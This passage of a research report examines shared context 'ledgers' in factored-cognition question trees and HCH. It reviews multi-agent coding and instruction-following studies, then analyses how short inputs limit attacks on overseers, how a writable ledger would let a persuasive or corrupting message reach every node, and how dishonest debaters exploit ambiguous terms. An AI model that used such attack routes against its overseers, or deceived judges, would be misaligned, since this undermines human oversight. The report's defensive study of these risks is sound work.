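|---|---|---|---|
| One agent for all four files | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Four agents | 30 | 17 | 47 |
| One agent for A and B, another for C and D | 30 | 1 | 31 |

(Illustration, with *α* = 1.)

Four agents do worse than one here because they save ten minutes and lose 17. Two agents still save the ten minutes and need to agree only on the function that D takes from B. This split follows the same approach as giving interdependent variables to a single worker in a constraint problem.

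Co-Coder separately handles files that many others depend on, groups the rest by how closely they are linked, and starts each file once the files it depends on exist. Its agents can therefore read finished code as well as the blueprint. Because the grouping and the timing changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Across 16 of the projects, the improvement over a single agent tended to be larger where files had more links (correlation of 0.65). But if almost every file depends on every other, the method puts them all in one group and the work becomes sequential again.

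Muku's planner works from a simpler description of each task, which lists the files the task will edit and the interfaces it uses. Tasks run in parallel only if they edit different files, and a task that changes an interface merges before the tasks that use it. Of nine simulated scenarios, one merged successfully when there was no coordination, four when there were warnings, and all nine when the planner was used. The simulated agents followed a script, and Muku wrote the descriptions by hand. A real parent would have to predict which tasks affect the same files.

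### Conflicts that no test catches

Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where a conflict often makes a test fail. The main agent could see from the nine failures in the file library where to look, and it could repair the code before handing it over. Even in programming, researchers can count only the conflicts that their tests detect. Mediratta and colleagues point out that collaborative writing and open-ended research have no comparable tests.

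The bus question has no tests either, so no error would appear if two branches used different discount rates. A ledger entry for the rate is therefore more valuable in a tree without tests than in a program with good ones, because a missed conflict is likely to reach the final answer.

Most branches could do without even that entry if the work were reorganised. Each branch could report its costs or benefits year by year, and a single node could do all the discounting. Only that node would need the rate, although the branches would still have to state their figures in the same year's prices. The choice of where to charge the buses is harder to isolate, but one worker could plan the vehicles, chargers and building work together for each option.

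## What does the added context cost each node?

A ledger with a dozen relevant entries adds little work for each node. A ledger that grows with the tree can take a person's whole time limit to read, and it makes stored answers harder to reuse. Whether the extra text also makes an AI model's answers worse depends less on its length than on how many requirements the model must handle at once and whether the node needs them.

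### More to read

Suppose that each question splits into four subquestions, and that the tree has five levels of splitting. It then has 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 nodes. If every question is 300 words long, the nodes read about 410,000 words in total. Sending all of them a 1,000-word ledger raises this to about 1.77 million. A person who reads 240 words a minute would spend just over four of their 15 minutes on the ledger before getting to the question. (All the calculations about this tree are illustrations.)

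The ledger may not stay that short, because each of the 341 nodes in this tree that split their question may have choices to record. If each adds two entries and every node receives everything written so far, the ledger ends with 682 entries. At 40 words per entry, that is about 27,000 words, or nearly two hours of reading. With inheritance, a node at the bottom receives only the ten entries written by the five nodes above it. Those come to 400 words, which take less than two minutes to read.

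More generally, if each node has *b* children, the tree has *L* levels of splitting and each splitting node adds *e* entries, the broadcast ledger ends with

*e* × (*b*^*L* − 1) / (*b* − 1)

entries, while a node at the bottom inherits *e* × *L*. One more level of splitting makes the broadcast ledger about *b* times longer but adds only *e* entries to what a bottom node inherits. If each level of the example tree finishes splitting before the next one starts, the nodes read about 745,000 entries between them under broadcast and about 13,000 with inheritance.

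A parent can compare this added reading with the rework that leaving an entry out might cause. Suppose a missing 40-word entry would mean repeating one of the four main branches. The branch's 341 nodes would have to reread a total of 102,300 words of questions. Sending the entry to all 1,365 nodes adds 54,600 words of reading, so it reduces expected reading only if the chance of a conflict without the entry is above 53%. Sending it only to the 20 nodes that need it adds 800 words, which lowers the threshold to 0.8%. This comparison counts only reading and assumes that someone notices the conflict. A conflict that reaches the final answer can do far more harm than a repeated branch.

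### Computing cost and attention

Prompt caching can avoid much of the added computation. The software stores the results of processing an opening passage that many prompts share, so later prompts can reuse them, and providers usually charge less for the cached part. If cached text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, the 1,000-word ledger adds as much to each node's bill as 100 words at full price. The total bill for the example tree then equals the full price of about 546,000 words instead of 1.77 million.

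Caching works best if the ledger comes before the question and is the same for as many nodes as possible. This conflicts with sending each node only the entries it needs, because two nodes with different selections share the cache only up to the first difference. Inheritance works better with caching, as long as the oldest entries come first. All nodes then share the top node's entries, and nodes within a branch also share that branch's entries.

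The model still has to work out which of the ledger's 1,000 words matter for the question, and it may act on some that don't. Human workers save no reading time, since each new worker has to read the ledger from the beginning.

### Fewer answers to reuse

Ought's proposal to reuse saved answers could keep a tree from proving the same lemma thousands of times, but an answer can be reused only if the whole input matches, including the ledger. Under full broadcast, a ledger that grows to 682 entries one at a time goes through 682 versions, and answers saved under one version can't be reused under the next. Under inheritance, the ledgers can differ between branches. The vehicle and maintenance branches might both ask how many days a year the town's buses run, but if they have inherited different entries, neither can use the other's answer, even if none of those entries affects the number of days.

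Entries behind unopened pointers don't cause these mismatches. Ought also considered software that learns when two differently worded questions mean the same thing. Such software might also learn which ledger entries it can ignore when matching questions. But a wrong match could return a present value calculated at a different discount rate, and the number wouldn't look odd.

### Standing instructions for programming agents

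Many software projects have an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md file that programming agents load at the start of every task, much as each node receives a broadcast ledger.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known ones. The agents worked without a context file, with an AI-generated one or, on the lesser-known projects, with one written by the project's developers. The developers' files averaged 641 words.

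Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on the popular projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. The generated files increased the cost of running the agents by 20% and 23% on the two sets of tasks.

The agents generally followed the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, the agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with less than 0.01 times when it did not. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched more of the project, and GPT-5.2 used 14–22% more reasoning tokens. Much of the extra cost therefore came from carrying out the instructions rather than reading them. The file's length had no significant effect on the results.

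Many of the files included a project overview, but the overviews did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only requirements that an agent can't find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions. By that standard, the bus ledger should include the discount rate but omit a description of the town's bus network if a node can look it up.

This experiment measures the drawbacks of standing instructions better than their benefits. A ledger's main purpose is to get separate agents to make the same choice, and the tasks did not require that. Following a convention also could not raise the success rate if no test checked for it, however much the developers cared about it.

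*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks from three projects with no added context, with the full AGENTS.md in the prompt, or with a set of pages to open as needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53%, 56% and 56% of its attempts, respectively, and Codex in 59%, 57% and 53%. Across 288 runs, none of the differences was significant. But the experiment had so few tasks that it would have missed even a true difference of 30 percentage points 43% of the time.

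Khatri examined attempts that had narrowly failed and found that better programming, not more information, would have fixed them. In one, the program had to renew a login token in advance, but the agent only made it retry after a failure.

The file for a project called opshin includes a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes, and this seemed to help. Claude Code ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt without added context, 2.4 times with the whole file, and 1.7 times with the separate page, and its average time fell from 45 minutes to 34. There were only five such tasks, the difference was not significant, and Khatri found it while exploring the data. Still, an entry like this could be worth including, since one sentence can prevent a slow mistake that an agent would otherwise repeat. Khatri also cites an earlier study in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and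 the amount of text the agents wrote.

In both experiments, the agents could read the project's code as well as the file. In *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation*, Polandra, Higo and Kula (2026) instead had AI agents rebuild five small Python libraries from descriptions alone. AI agents also wrote the descriptions, using every combination of five kinds of information: an overview, the main functions, implementation details, tests, and steps for rebuilding the library.

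Even here, more kinds of information did not reliably help. With GPT-5.4, 13% of the rebuilt libraries passed all the original tests, and the highest success rates came from descriptions with only one to three kinds of information. Of the 80 descriptions that included steps for rebuilding, 13 led to a library that passed every test, compared with 6 of the 80 that included an overview. None of the libraries rebuilt with the smaller Gemma 4 passed every test. Polandra and colleagues tried each combination only once per library and model, so a difference of a few libraries could be due to chance.

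### Nothing, everything or a selection

An agent that delegates work can also choose the context for each subtask. Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AORCHESTRA* on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require several steps, such as searching the web and processing files. They varied only the subagents' context, keeping the model, tools and general instructions the same.

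| Context for the subagents | Reported score | Score recalculated from the three difficulty levels |
|---|---|---|
| Only the subtask | 86% | 84% (42 of 50) |
| Everything the main agent had | 84% | 84% (42 of 50) |
| A selection by the main agent | 96% | 92% (46 of 50) |

The reported averages don't quite match the scores for the separate difficulty levels, which fit groups of 19, 27 and 4 tasks. With either set of figures, passing on a selection of the context did best, and passing on everything did no better than passing on nothing. The selection's advantage is only four to six tasks, so a larger test could give a noticeably different figure.

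Ruan and colleagues report that subagents given no context lacked details from earlier steps, while those given the full context also received irrelevant material. This supports selecting context, but the main agent was mostly selecting findings from earlier work. A ledger also has to include decisions, and a parent may find it harder to predict which subquestions will depend on a decision than which will need a particular web page.

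### Following every entry at once

A node with a long ledger may have to obey many entries in the same answer. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues tested a simple version of this problem with a benchmark called IFScale. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. With all 500, even the best models included only 68% of them.

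*Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that some models were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly, while others declined steadily or dropped sharply from the start. With 150 to 200 words in the list, models missed those near the end noticeably more often than those near the beginning.

Newer models do far better. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026) reports that when the test was repeated in May 2026, current models could include all 500 words. GPT-5.5 generally included 99% of the words even when the list had 5,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000, while Claude Opus 4.7 left out about half at 5,000.

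But a report can satisfy "include the word 'customer'" in one sentence and then ignore the instruction. Many rules apply to a whole answer, and these are harder to combine. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five models to write short essays under 10 to 160 rules. The rules included an exact number of paragraphs, a required closing sentence, and words to use or avoid. Claude Sonnet 5 had these results:

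| Rules | Essays that followed every rule | Success rate per rule that would produce this |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | – |

(The last column is an illustration. It assumes that all rules are equally hard and that failures are independent.)

At 80 rules, all five models were at or near zero. Formatting the rules as a list, a table or prose made little difference, except for one model that did much worse with prose and tables.

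The drop is so steep because an essay fails if it breaks even one rule. If a model follows each of *n* rules independently with probability *p*, it follows all of them with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% per rule, this gives 90% for ten rules and 45% for 80. A ledger can have the same problem if every entry applies to the same answer, although breaking a minor convention does less harm than using the wrong discount rate.

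Vasileva (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* that a model's failures to follow different rules are nearly independent of each other. In tests of 15 models with one to 12 rules, the share of answers that met every rule fell below half at seven rules for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and at three or fewer for 12 of the others. Each added rule reduced compliance with rules about structure, such as the number of paragraphs, about twice as much as compliance with rules about word choice. Asking the models to plan first did not help, and letting them correct their answer or make several attempts enabled them to follow only one or two more rules.

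A dozen typical ledger entries should be much easier to follow than a dozen of Vasileva's rules. A rule against using a certain letter requires attention to every word, while a branch needs the discount rate only when it adds amounts from different years.

*AGENTIF* (2025) used instructions from real agent applications, which averaged 1,723 words and about 12 constraints each. According to Kutomanov, even the best of the 2025 models tested fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. The constraints included complicated conditions and descriptions of tools. *AGENTIF* suggests splitting such tasks into subtasks with shorter instructions. Factored reasoning already does this, but passing a ledger to every subtask makes the instructions longer again.

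The number of instructions is one of the problems. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) gave models up to 20 instructions drawn at random from a pool of 22. The models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. When given 20, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%.

Part of this decline was unavoidable because the pool contained 15 pairs of instructions that no answer could satisfy together, such as writing at most 50 words and writing at least 150. A random set of 20 instructions contains about 12 of these pairs on average. A better model wouldn't prevent these failures, but a parent that reads through the ledger can remove one instruction from each pair.

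A parent could also have a strong model edit the ledger once for all nodes. Anand and Chattaraj had Claude Sonnet 4.6 group the instructions, merge overlapping ones and state which took priority in a conflict. For sets of eight or more instructions, this raised the share followed by 11 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and by 3 for Gemini. It made no reliable difference for Sonnet itself.

Extra requirements can also make the main answer worse. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which a requirement about the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. In the same work, when a prompt had accumulated many requirements, repeating the instruction at the end often restored compliance to 90–100%. A system could therefore put the whole ledger first, where caching works best, and repeat the two or three most important entries after the question.

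### Finding one entry

Looking up a single entry is much easier than following all of them. In another experiment, Eliav gave the models about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens of an invented reference work and asked for specific facts, such as the name of a star. All five models answered at least 98% correctly at lengths up to 64,000 tokens. The 682-entry ledger from the example tree would be roughly 36,000 tokens long, so a recent model could probably find any entry it was asked about.

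The models were less reliably accurate with longer texts. At 512,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 67–87% of questions correctly, depending on the format. The models never invented a fact that was missing from the text, but they declined to answer more often as the text got longer. When Eliav asked Sonnet 5 whether a false statement about the text was right, it declined 15% of the time with the shortest text and 79% with the longest.

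The questions in this test named the thing to look up, but a worker at a node in a question tree first has to realise that an entry is needed, and the one counting parking spaces might not. A longer ledger also contains more entries that could matter unexpectedly.

### What fresh contexts gain and lose

MAKER, the system Meyerson and colleagues used to solve the million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle, is the strongest case for keeping contexts short. Every call needed the strategy in its prompt, so the shared text contained nothing irrelevant.

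In a run of that length, even a small distraction could have spoiled the result. As an illustration, if extra text had raised the error rate of a single call from 1% to 2%, the expected number of wrong moves under the same voting rule would have risen from about one to about nine.

Fresh contexts can also lower accuracy. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen et al., 2023) compared three ways for a model to reason about 1,200 multiple-choice questions: writing one continuous argument, asking and answering subquestions in a single context, and answering each subquestion in a new context. The paper also measured faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects what actually determines the answer.

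| | Continuous argument | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after someone put mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt was misleading | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

If mistakes in the reasoning rarely change the answer, the model probably wasn't relying on that reasoning. Most of the improvement on this measure came from using subquestions at all. The fresh contexts mainly protected the model from misleading prompts, such as those where the user suggests a wrong answer. They also account for nearly all of the loss in accuracy, since subquestions answered in one context were almost as accurate as the continuous argument.

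A ledger could recover some of that accuracy by giving each node the facts it lacks. But Radhakrishnan and colleagues expected the protection to hold only if the subquestions don't contain the misleading information. An entry such as "The council expects electric buses to be cheaper" would expose every node that reads it to a possible bias. The discount rate specifies how a node should calculate without suggesting which side should win.

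*Subagents vs Agent Skills* (Piriyakulkij, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found that fresh contexts can also improve accuracy. It compared two ways of giving AI agents written procedures for parts of 64 long tasks. The main agent either loaded a procedure into its own context or handed that part of the task to a subagent, which started with the procedure and any information the main agent passed on.

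The result depended on how the procedures were written. The original procedures rarely specified what information a subagent needed or what it should return, and loading them into the main context worked as well as using subagents, or better. With new procedures that stated both, subagents did better, especially when the model was small. Their advantage also held up better when the researchers added descriptions of irrelevant tools to the context.

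Subagents used substantially more tokens in total, because the main agent had to repeat information it already had. But for the stronger models, the longest single context was shorter on more than 80% of the tasks. The experiment measured accuracy, not faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether the benefit that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found still holds for recent models.

The result suggests that each subquestion in a question tree should name the entries the worker needs and the form the answer should take. This may be harder than it was in the experiment, where Piriyakulkij and colleagues had an AI write the new procedures from successful attempts at the same tasks. A parent has to write its subquestions before anyone has done the work.

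## Does a ledger weaken the small-context case for HCH?

A ledger does little to weaken the case for HCH as Christiano first defined it, because that definition allows questions of any length. It is a much bigger problem for low-bandwidth oversight, a stricter version in which each person sees so little that someone could, in principle, check every possible input for danger. That version may allow a ledger with a few fixed-option entries, but not one in which any node can write free text.

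### Two different limits on context

In *Humans Consulting HCH*, the only limit on a question is what one human can handle. The commenter Rafael Harth treats HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the person and the time each copy has to think. Vaniver suggests that a copy of Hugh could pass down "the whole stack trace so far", the chain of questions that led to the current one, so that copies further down could notice if the tree was looping. That could easily be more context than a short ledger, and the definition permits it.

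The stricter limit comes from Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification*, which is about how to keep a group of copies of one person cooperative. Christiano calls people or AI systems corrigible if they are honest, volunteer helpful information and follow the instructions of whoever they are working for. An attack is a sequence of messages that makes them stop being corrigible, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Adding more copies doesn't help, because every copy that reads the argument will fall for it.

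William Saunders (2018) describes the two resulting kinds of overseer in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. In this training method, an overseer solves problems with the help of AI assistants, a new AI learns to do what the whole group does, and copies of the new AI become the next assistants. The overseer does the job of a node in a question tree.

A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, reads as much of the input as time allows, and can look at the results of delegated tasks. They could judge a difficult decision from a summary of its factors, much as any competent person would. For a problem from a mathematics textbook, they could read a few pages and delegate the rest to others who also have the book and 15 minutes.

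A low-bandwidth overseer can process only a limited set of inputs, including the original question and the answers that come back, although it can pass other information along unread. Saunders quotes Christiano on how such overseers might recognise a cat in a picture. The claim that it is a cat rests on the claim that it has pointy ears, which rests on a claim about two lines meeting at 60 degrees, and so on down to single pixels. Overseers could work through these claims from the pixels upwards without any of them seeing the whole picture.

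A 1,000-word ledger would cost a high-bandwidth overseer about four minutes. A low-bandwidth overseer could not read it at all.

### Why a small set of inputs might be safe

Christiano's argument assigns a complexity to every question. Suppose the simplest attack on a person has complexity *k*ᴬ, and the group can break every question into pieces simpler than that. Then no individual reads an attack, and corrupting the group takes an attack more complex than *k*ᴬ. Building groups out of groups might eventually put the simplest attack out of reach. This works only if the questions too simple to break down further are safe.

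Christiano thought that people could test this. Someone who makes up a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year. At that rate, ten people would need 50 years to produce 100 million (10⁸), but he suspected that people looking for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. Going by intuition rather than measurement, he felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ questions to contain no attack and fairly unsafe relying on 10³⁰ to contain none. He did not know where between these numbers attacks would start to appear.

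Saunders converted the two numbers into amounts of text and pictures:

| Kind of input | 10⁸ possible inputs | 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Pixels with 16 shades of grey | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The estimate for typical English is about 2.6 bits per word, where a bit is one yes/no choice. That seems low for a short question without any surrounding text, so the real word allowance is probably smaller.

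With so few inputs, one could record a person's response to each and replace the person with a lookup table. Saunders concludes that anyone who doubts a task could be done through any number of lookups in such a table should also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could do it.

### What a ledger does to the numbers

An input of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values. Adding *L* bits of ledger multiplies this by 2^*L*. Suppose a question has 20 bits and each ledger entry picks one of 16 options, which takes four bits:

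| What the node reads | Bits | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 20 | 1.0 million |
| With one entry | 24 | 17 million |
| With two entries | 28 | 268 million |
| With five entries | 40 | 1.1 trillion |
| With 20 entries | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

(Illustration.)

The second entry takes the total past 10⁸, and the twentieth takes it past 10³⁰. Entries in ordinary English use up the allowance much faster. By Saunders's conversion, a single 40-word entry has more than 10³⁰ possible versions, not counting the question.

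Counting every possible text exaggerates the danger, since a plain instruction to use a 3% discount rate is unlikely to corrupt anyone. Christiano's measure of complexity allows for this. He imagines picking a question at random by any method that is not actively evil. If this produces the question *Q* with probability *μ*(*Q*), its complexity is

*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a thousand tries has a complexity of about ten bits, however long it is. Christiano was sure that this was not the right definition and expected to find a better one. But even with this measure, a ledger under full broadcast causes two problems. (Applying the measure to ledgers is this report's illustration.)

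First, no input can be simpler than the ledger it contains. If every node receives the ledger *ℓ* with its question, the chance of producing both together can't exceed the chance of producing the ledger, so

*k*(*Q*, *ℓ*) ≥ *k*(*ℓ*).

Splitting the question makes *Q* simpler but leaves *ℓ* unchanged. If the ledger is more complex than the simplest attack, Christiano's argument no longer shows that individuals are safe, however finely the group divides its work.

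The other problem is that a ledger can reveal where a subquestion came from. In Christiano's analysis, a subquestion is simpler than its parent if many different parents could have produced it. "When did [a] happen?" might belong to a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. If every question has *N* subquestions, and *M* equally likely parents could have produced this one, his inequality gives

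*k*(*Q*′) < *k*(*Q*) − log₂ *M* + log₂ 2*N*.

With 16 subquestions per question, the inequality guarantees that a subquestion is simpler than its parent only if there are at least 32 possible parents. A request to discount 12 payments of $1.0m at 3% could come from thousands of projects. But if the request includes the whole bus ledger, with the $60m cap and the choice of where to charge, only a few similar questions could have produced it. With four possible parents, the inequality allows the subquestion to be almost three bits more complex than its parent. Sending each node only the entries it needs therefore improves security as well as saving reading time.

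### Fixing the ledger before the run

A fixed ledger, written in advance, adds no variation during the run. A 20-bit question still has only about a million possible values, each with the same ledger, and reviewers can examine that ledger carefully once. This is a good defence for a system that always does the same job, such as the one that solved the Towers of Hanoi with the same strategy in every prompt.

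Reviewers would still have to test the ledger together with the questions, since a persuasive argument could be split between the two. At Christiano's rate of one question every 30 seconds, ten people could review a million questions in about six months. They would have to start again for the next project, because its ledger would be different. A guarantee that covers 1,000 possible ledgers has to cover a billion combinations of ledger and question, even if each run uses only one ledger. So fixing the ledger in advance protects a particular run but doesn't reduce the number of inputs that a general guarantee has to cover.

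It is also unclear who could write the ledger. If every overseer is low-bandwidth, nobody can read the town's whole question and the documents that come with it. A person outside the tree could read everything, but an attack hidden in the documents could corrupt that person, whose ledger every node will read. The nodes could instead assemble the ledger piece by piece, but they would have to do so without a ledger.

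Limiting ledger entries to a fixed menu would reduce both problems. The town could allow only two discount rates, 3% and 7%, and two places to charge, the depot and the route. That gives four possible ledgers, and about four million combinations of ledger and 20-bit question. An attacker who controlled the ledger could choose the wrong rate but could not add an argument. However, the entries couldn't include free-text reasons, which help a worker notice when an entry no longer makes sense.

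### Read-only and writable ledgers

Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, distinguishes two versions of HCH. In weak HCH, the copies can only ask, break down and answer questions. In strong HCH, they can also talk to each other directly and read from and write to a shared memory. According to Zhu, most people mean the weak version when they say HCH, but Christiano had come to mean the strong one. One version of HCH therefore already includes a writable ledger.

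A read-only ledger keeps the separation between branches that weak HCH provides. A bad answer from the worker who prices chargers can affect the vehicle branch only if a node above both passes it on. If that node accepts only a number, a manipulative essay can't get through. A parent can also add entries for its own branch without breaking the rule, because they are part of the questions it sends down, though they make those questions longer.

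A writable ledger lets the worker who prices chargers send text straight to every other node, whereas with a read-only ledger that worker can reach other branches only through a parent. To illustrate occasional failures, Christiano imagines having an irresistible urge to watch the world burn on one day in a million. In the discussion below *Humans Consulting HCH*, he guesses that a tree with ten levels, ten subquestions per question and a day for each person might be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people can use pointers, though he adds that most people are less optimistic. As an illustration, if the top node counts as the first level, that tree takes about 1.1 billion days of work, so about 1,100 workers would have the urge. With a writable ledger, any of them could address the whole tree.

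The tree could put a single worker in charge of changes to the ledger, as several AI systems do. That blocks most direct attacks, but the worker has to read proposals from all the branches, and anyone who corrupts that worker controls the ledger that every node reads. A menu is useful here too, because the worker could then be shown only the option chosen in each proposal.

Giving up writable memory also has a drawback. Zhu thinks it would be hard for weak HCH to design a rocket using copies of someone who doesn't know calculus. In strong HCH, the shared memory could hold the knowledge the copies accumulate, while each copy acts like an ant in a colony. Zhu says he is confused about how this would work in detail.

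### Can pointers keep each view small?

Pointers of the kind Ought proposed would let low-bandwidth overseers use a ledger that none of them could read in full. An overseer could ask whether the rate behind [C1] is above 5% and get a yes or no without seeing the entry. Only the text an overseer opens counts towards their limit, so the length of the whole ledger matters much less.

The node still needs to know which pointer to open. The list of titles in a 682-entry ledger is far too long for an overseer who can read about ten words. Other nodes could search the list by repeatedly halving it, since ten yes/no questions can single out one of up to 1,024 entries. This adds work but keeps each step small.

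Such a search begins only if someone suspects that a relevant entry exists, and a worker who sees only ten words of a question has little basis for suspecting it. The system could require a search for every question, but some node would then have to judge whether an entry about charging affects a question about floor space, which may require knowing a good deal about depots. Pointers therefore help more with the ledger's size than with deciding which entries are relevant.

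### Can small contexts add up to connected thought?

The objection so far has been that a ledger gives nodes too much context. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2018) argues that workers with small contexts have too little.

Yudkowsky recalls Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass work to one another without anyone having a picture of the whole. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following rules. The man can't use the rules to get his favourite dish, because he doesn't know when he is ordering food. Yudkowsky thinks good and moral workers would also be unable to steer a system whose overall activity none of them understands.

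His test case is Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks that he thinks nobody could grasp without really understanding calculus. The workers in his example know arithmetic and could learn algebra, but that would use up the one day they have. He can't see how they would invent the technique except by following a program they don't understand, in which case their good intentions would not influence what the program does.

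Christiano agrees that well-meaning workers can jointly produce something harmful. But he thinks the harm comes from particular pressures within a system, not simply from the workers' ignorance of the whole. He plans to start with agents free of these pressures and combine them without adding new ones. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about how far people can break down hard thinking, and hopes to settle it with experiments on simpler tasks. Ought's small experiments with volunteers did not come close to settling it.

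One reader in the comments thought that a large number of scientists with a week each could probably match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that this would work with ten minutes each. A week gives a scientist time to learn what the others have found and build on it. With only ten minutes, the knowledge has to exist outside anyone's head, and the scientists become "human transistors". Someone argued in reply that the group would have to divide up the knowledge as well as the work. If a theory consists of two constraints, for example, one person could be responsible for each. The same person asked what a single mind can do with its knowledge that such a group could not.

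A ledger answers only part of Yudkowsky's objection, because it can pass on decisions and goals but not understanding. The entry "Use Hessian-free optimization" would not help someone who has never seen calculus. Passing on goals may still matter for safety. In Zhu's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes getting more views, and another, which doesn't know why views matter, counts every view three times. An entry stating the real goal would give the second group a chance to notice the mistake. The entry would also reach the hundredth level of a tree in its original words, whereas a goal that each level restates for the next may end up badly distorted.

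Yudkowsky's objection is therefore a reason to tell nodes more about the whole task, while the argument from counting inputs is a reason to tell them less. Adding goals to the ledger makes nodes somewhat less likely to do harm unknowingly, but somewhat more likely to be corrupted by a message.

Christiano accepts that very small inputs sacrifice some abilities. People who read a whole French sentence can translate it using knowledge they couldn't put into words. If nobody may see the whole sentence, the group loses that knowledge, and its members may eventually have to use a dictionary. A ledger couldn't restore the knowledge, because nobody can write it down. Wei Dai, who suggested this example, also pointed out difficulties in learning to be corrigible from small pieces. In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano awarded $5,000 for that criticism and the surrounding discussion,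 and $3,000 to Eric Langlois for arguing that making a group harder to attack than its members is probably more difficult than it seems.

### How persuasive messages spread

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, the user cousin_it imagines a "universal answer" that brainwashes any Hugh who reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano replies that the definition has more than one solution if the chain of questions never ends, and that somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

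A message can spread even if it brainwashes no one and no worker means harm. If workers pass on the answers they find most convincing, a large tree will select for convincing answers, including some false ones. Christiano lists this kind of selection among the ways a group of corrigible people could go wrong. He thinks the problem is probably solvable but says the tools for analysing it are missing.

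A ledger can make the route much shorter. In the example tree of 1,365 nodes, five people in turn have to accept a claim from the bottom before it becomes part of the final answer. If each accepts a false but persuasive claim 10% of the time, it gets through once in 100,000 attempts. If workers can propose ledger entries, the claim has to convince only the person who approves them, which happens once in ten attempts, and then every node reads it. (Illustration. It assumes that each person judges the claim independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same person.)

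### Asking for a definition only when a dispute depends on it

A different way to deal with missing context is to leave terms undefined until someone disagrees about them. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues developed such a method, called cross-examination, in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). In a debate, two AI systems defend different answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The researchers replaced the AI systems with two human experts, one honest and one dishonest, and gave them physics puzzles. Because the dishonest expert could often dodge questions in free discussion, the researchers introduced rounds. Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and whoever wins the last claim wins the debate. An argument can have at most 250 characters.

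With so little context, ambiguous words became a serious problem. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, the total displacement doesn't increase. The debater can switch to whichever meaning helps defend the step being challenged.

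A ledger could define "the iceberg" at the start, but only if someone realised that the word needed a definition. With cross-examination, the system saves a copy of a debater each time that debater makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument has since come under attack, so it can't adapt its answer. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater chooses to quote, with at most 200 characters each for the question and the answer.

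Barnes and colleagues give an example about prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two more "between 5 and 10". Under cross-examination, the debater says that the second range excludes 5, which makes the claim about that range false because only 7 is left. Including 5 would make that claim true, but the argument would then count 5 twice. The honest debater can attack whichever step the definition makes false.

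Nobody has to define "between" for the parts of the argument that don't depend on it. This can save a lot of reading, because a debate needs to follow only a small part of a question tree. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that checking every leaf takes *q*^*d* queries if each question has *q* subquestions and the tree has *d* levels, and that a good protocol should avoid most of the nodes. For example, a tree with four subquestions per question and five levels has 1,024 leaves, but a debate that picks one disputed claim per round passes through only five nodes below the top.

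However, the debaters need much more context than the judge. The honest debater has to know the whole argument well enough to see which word matters, and a question tree may have no worker who does. If two isolated branches use different discount rates, neither has an opponent who would ask about the difference. A system could add debaters who read both branches, but those debaters would be high-bandwidth.

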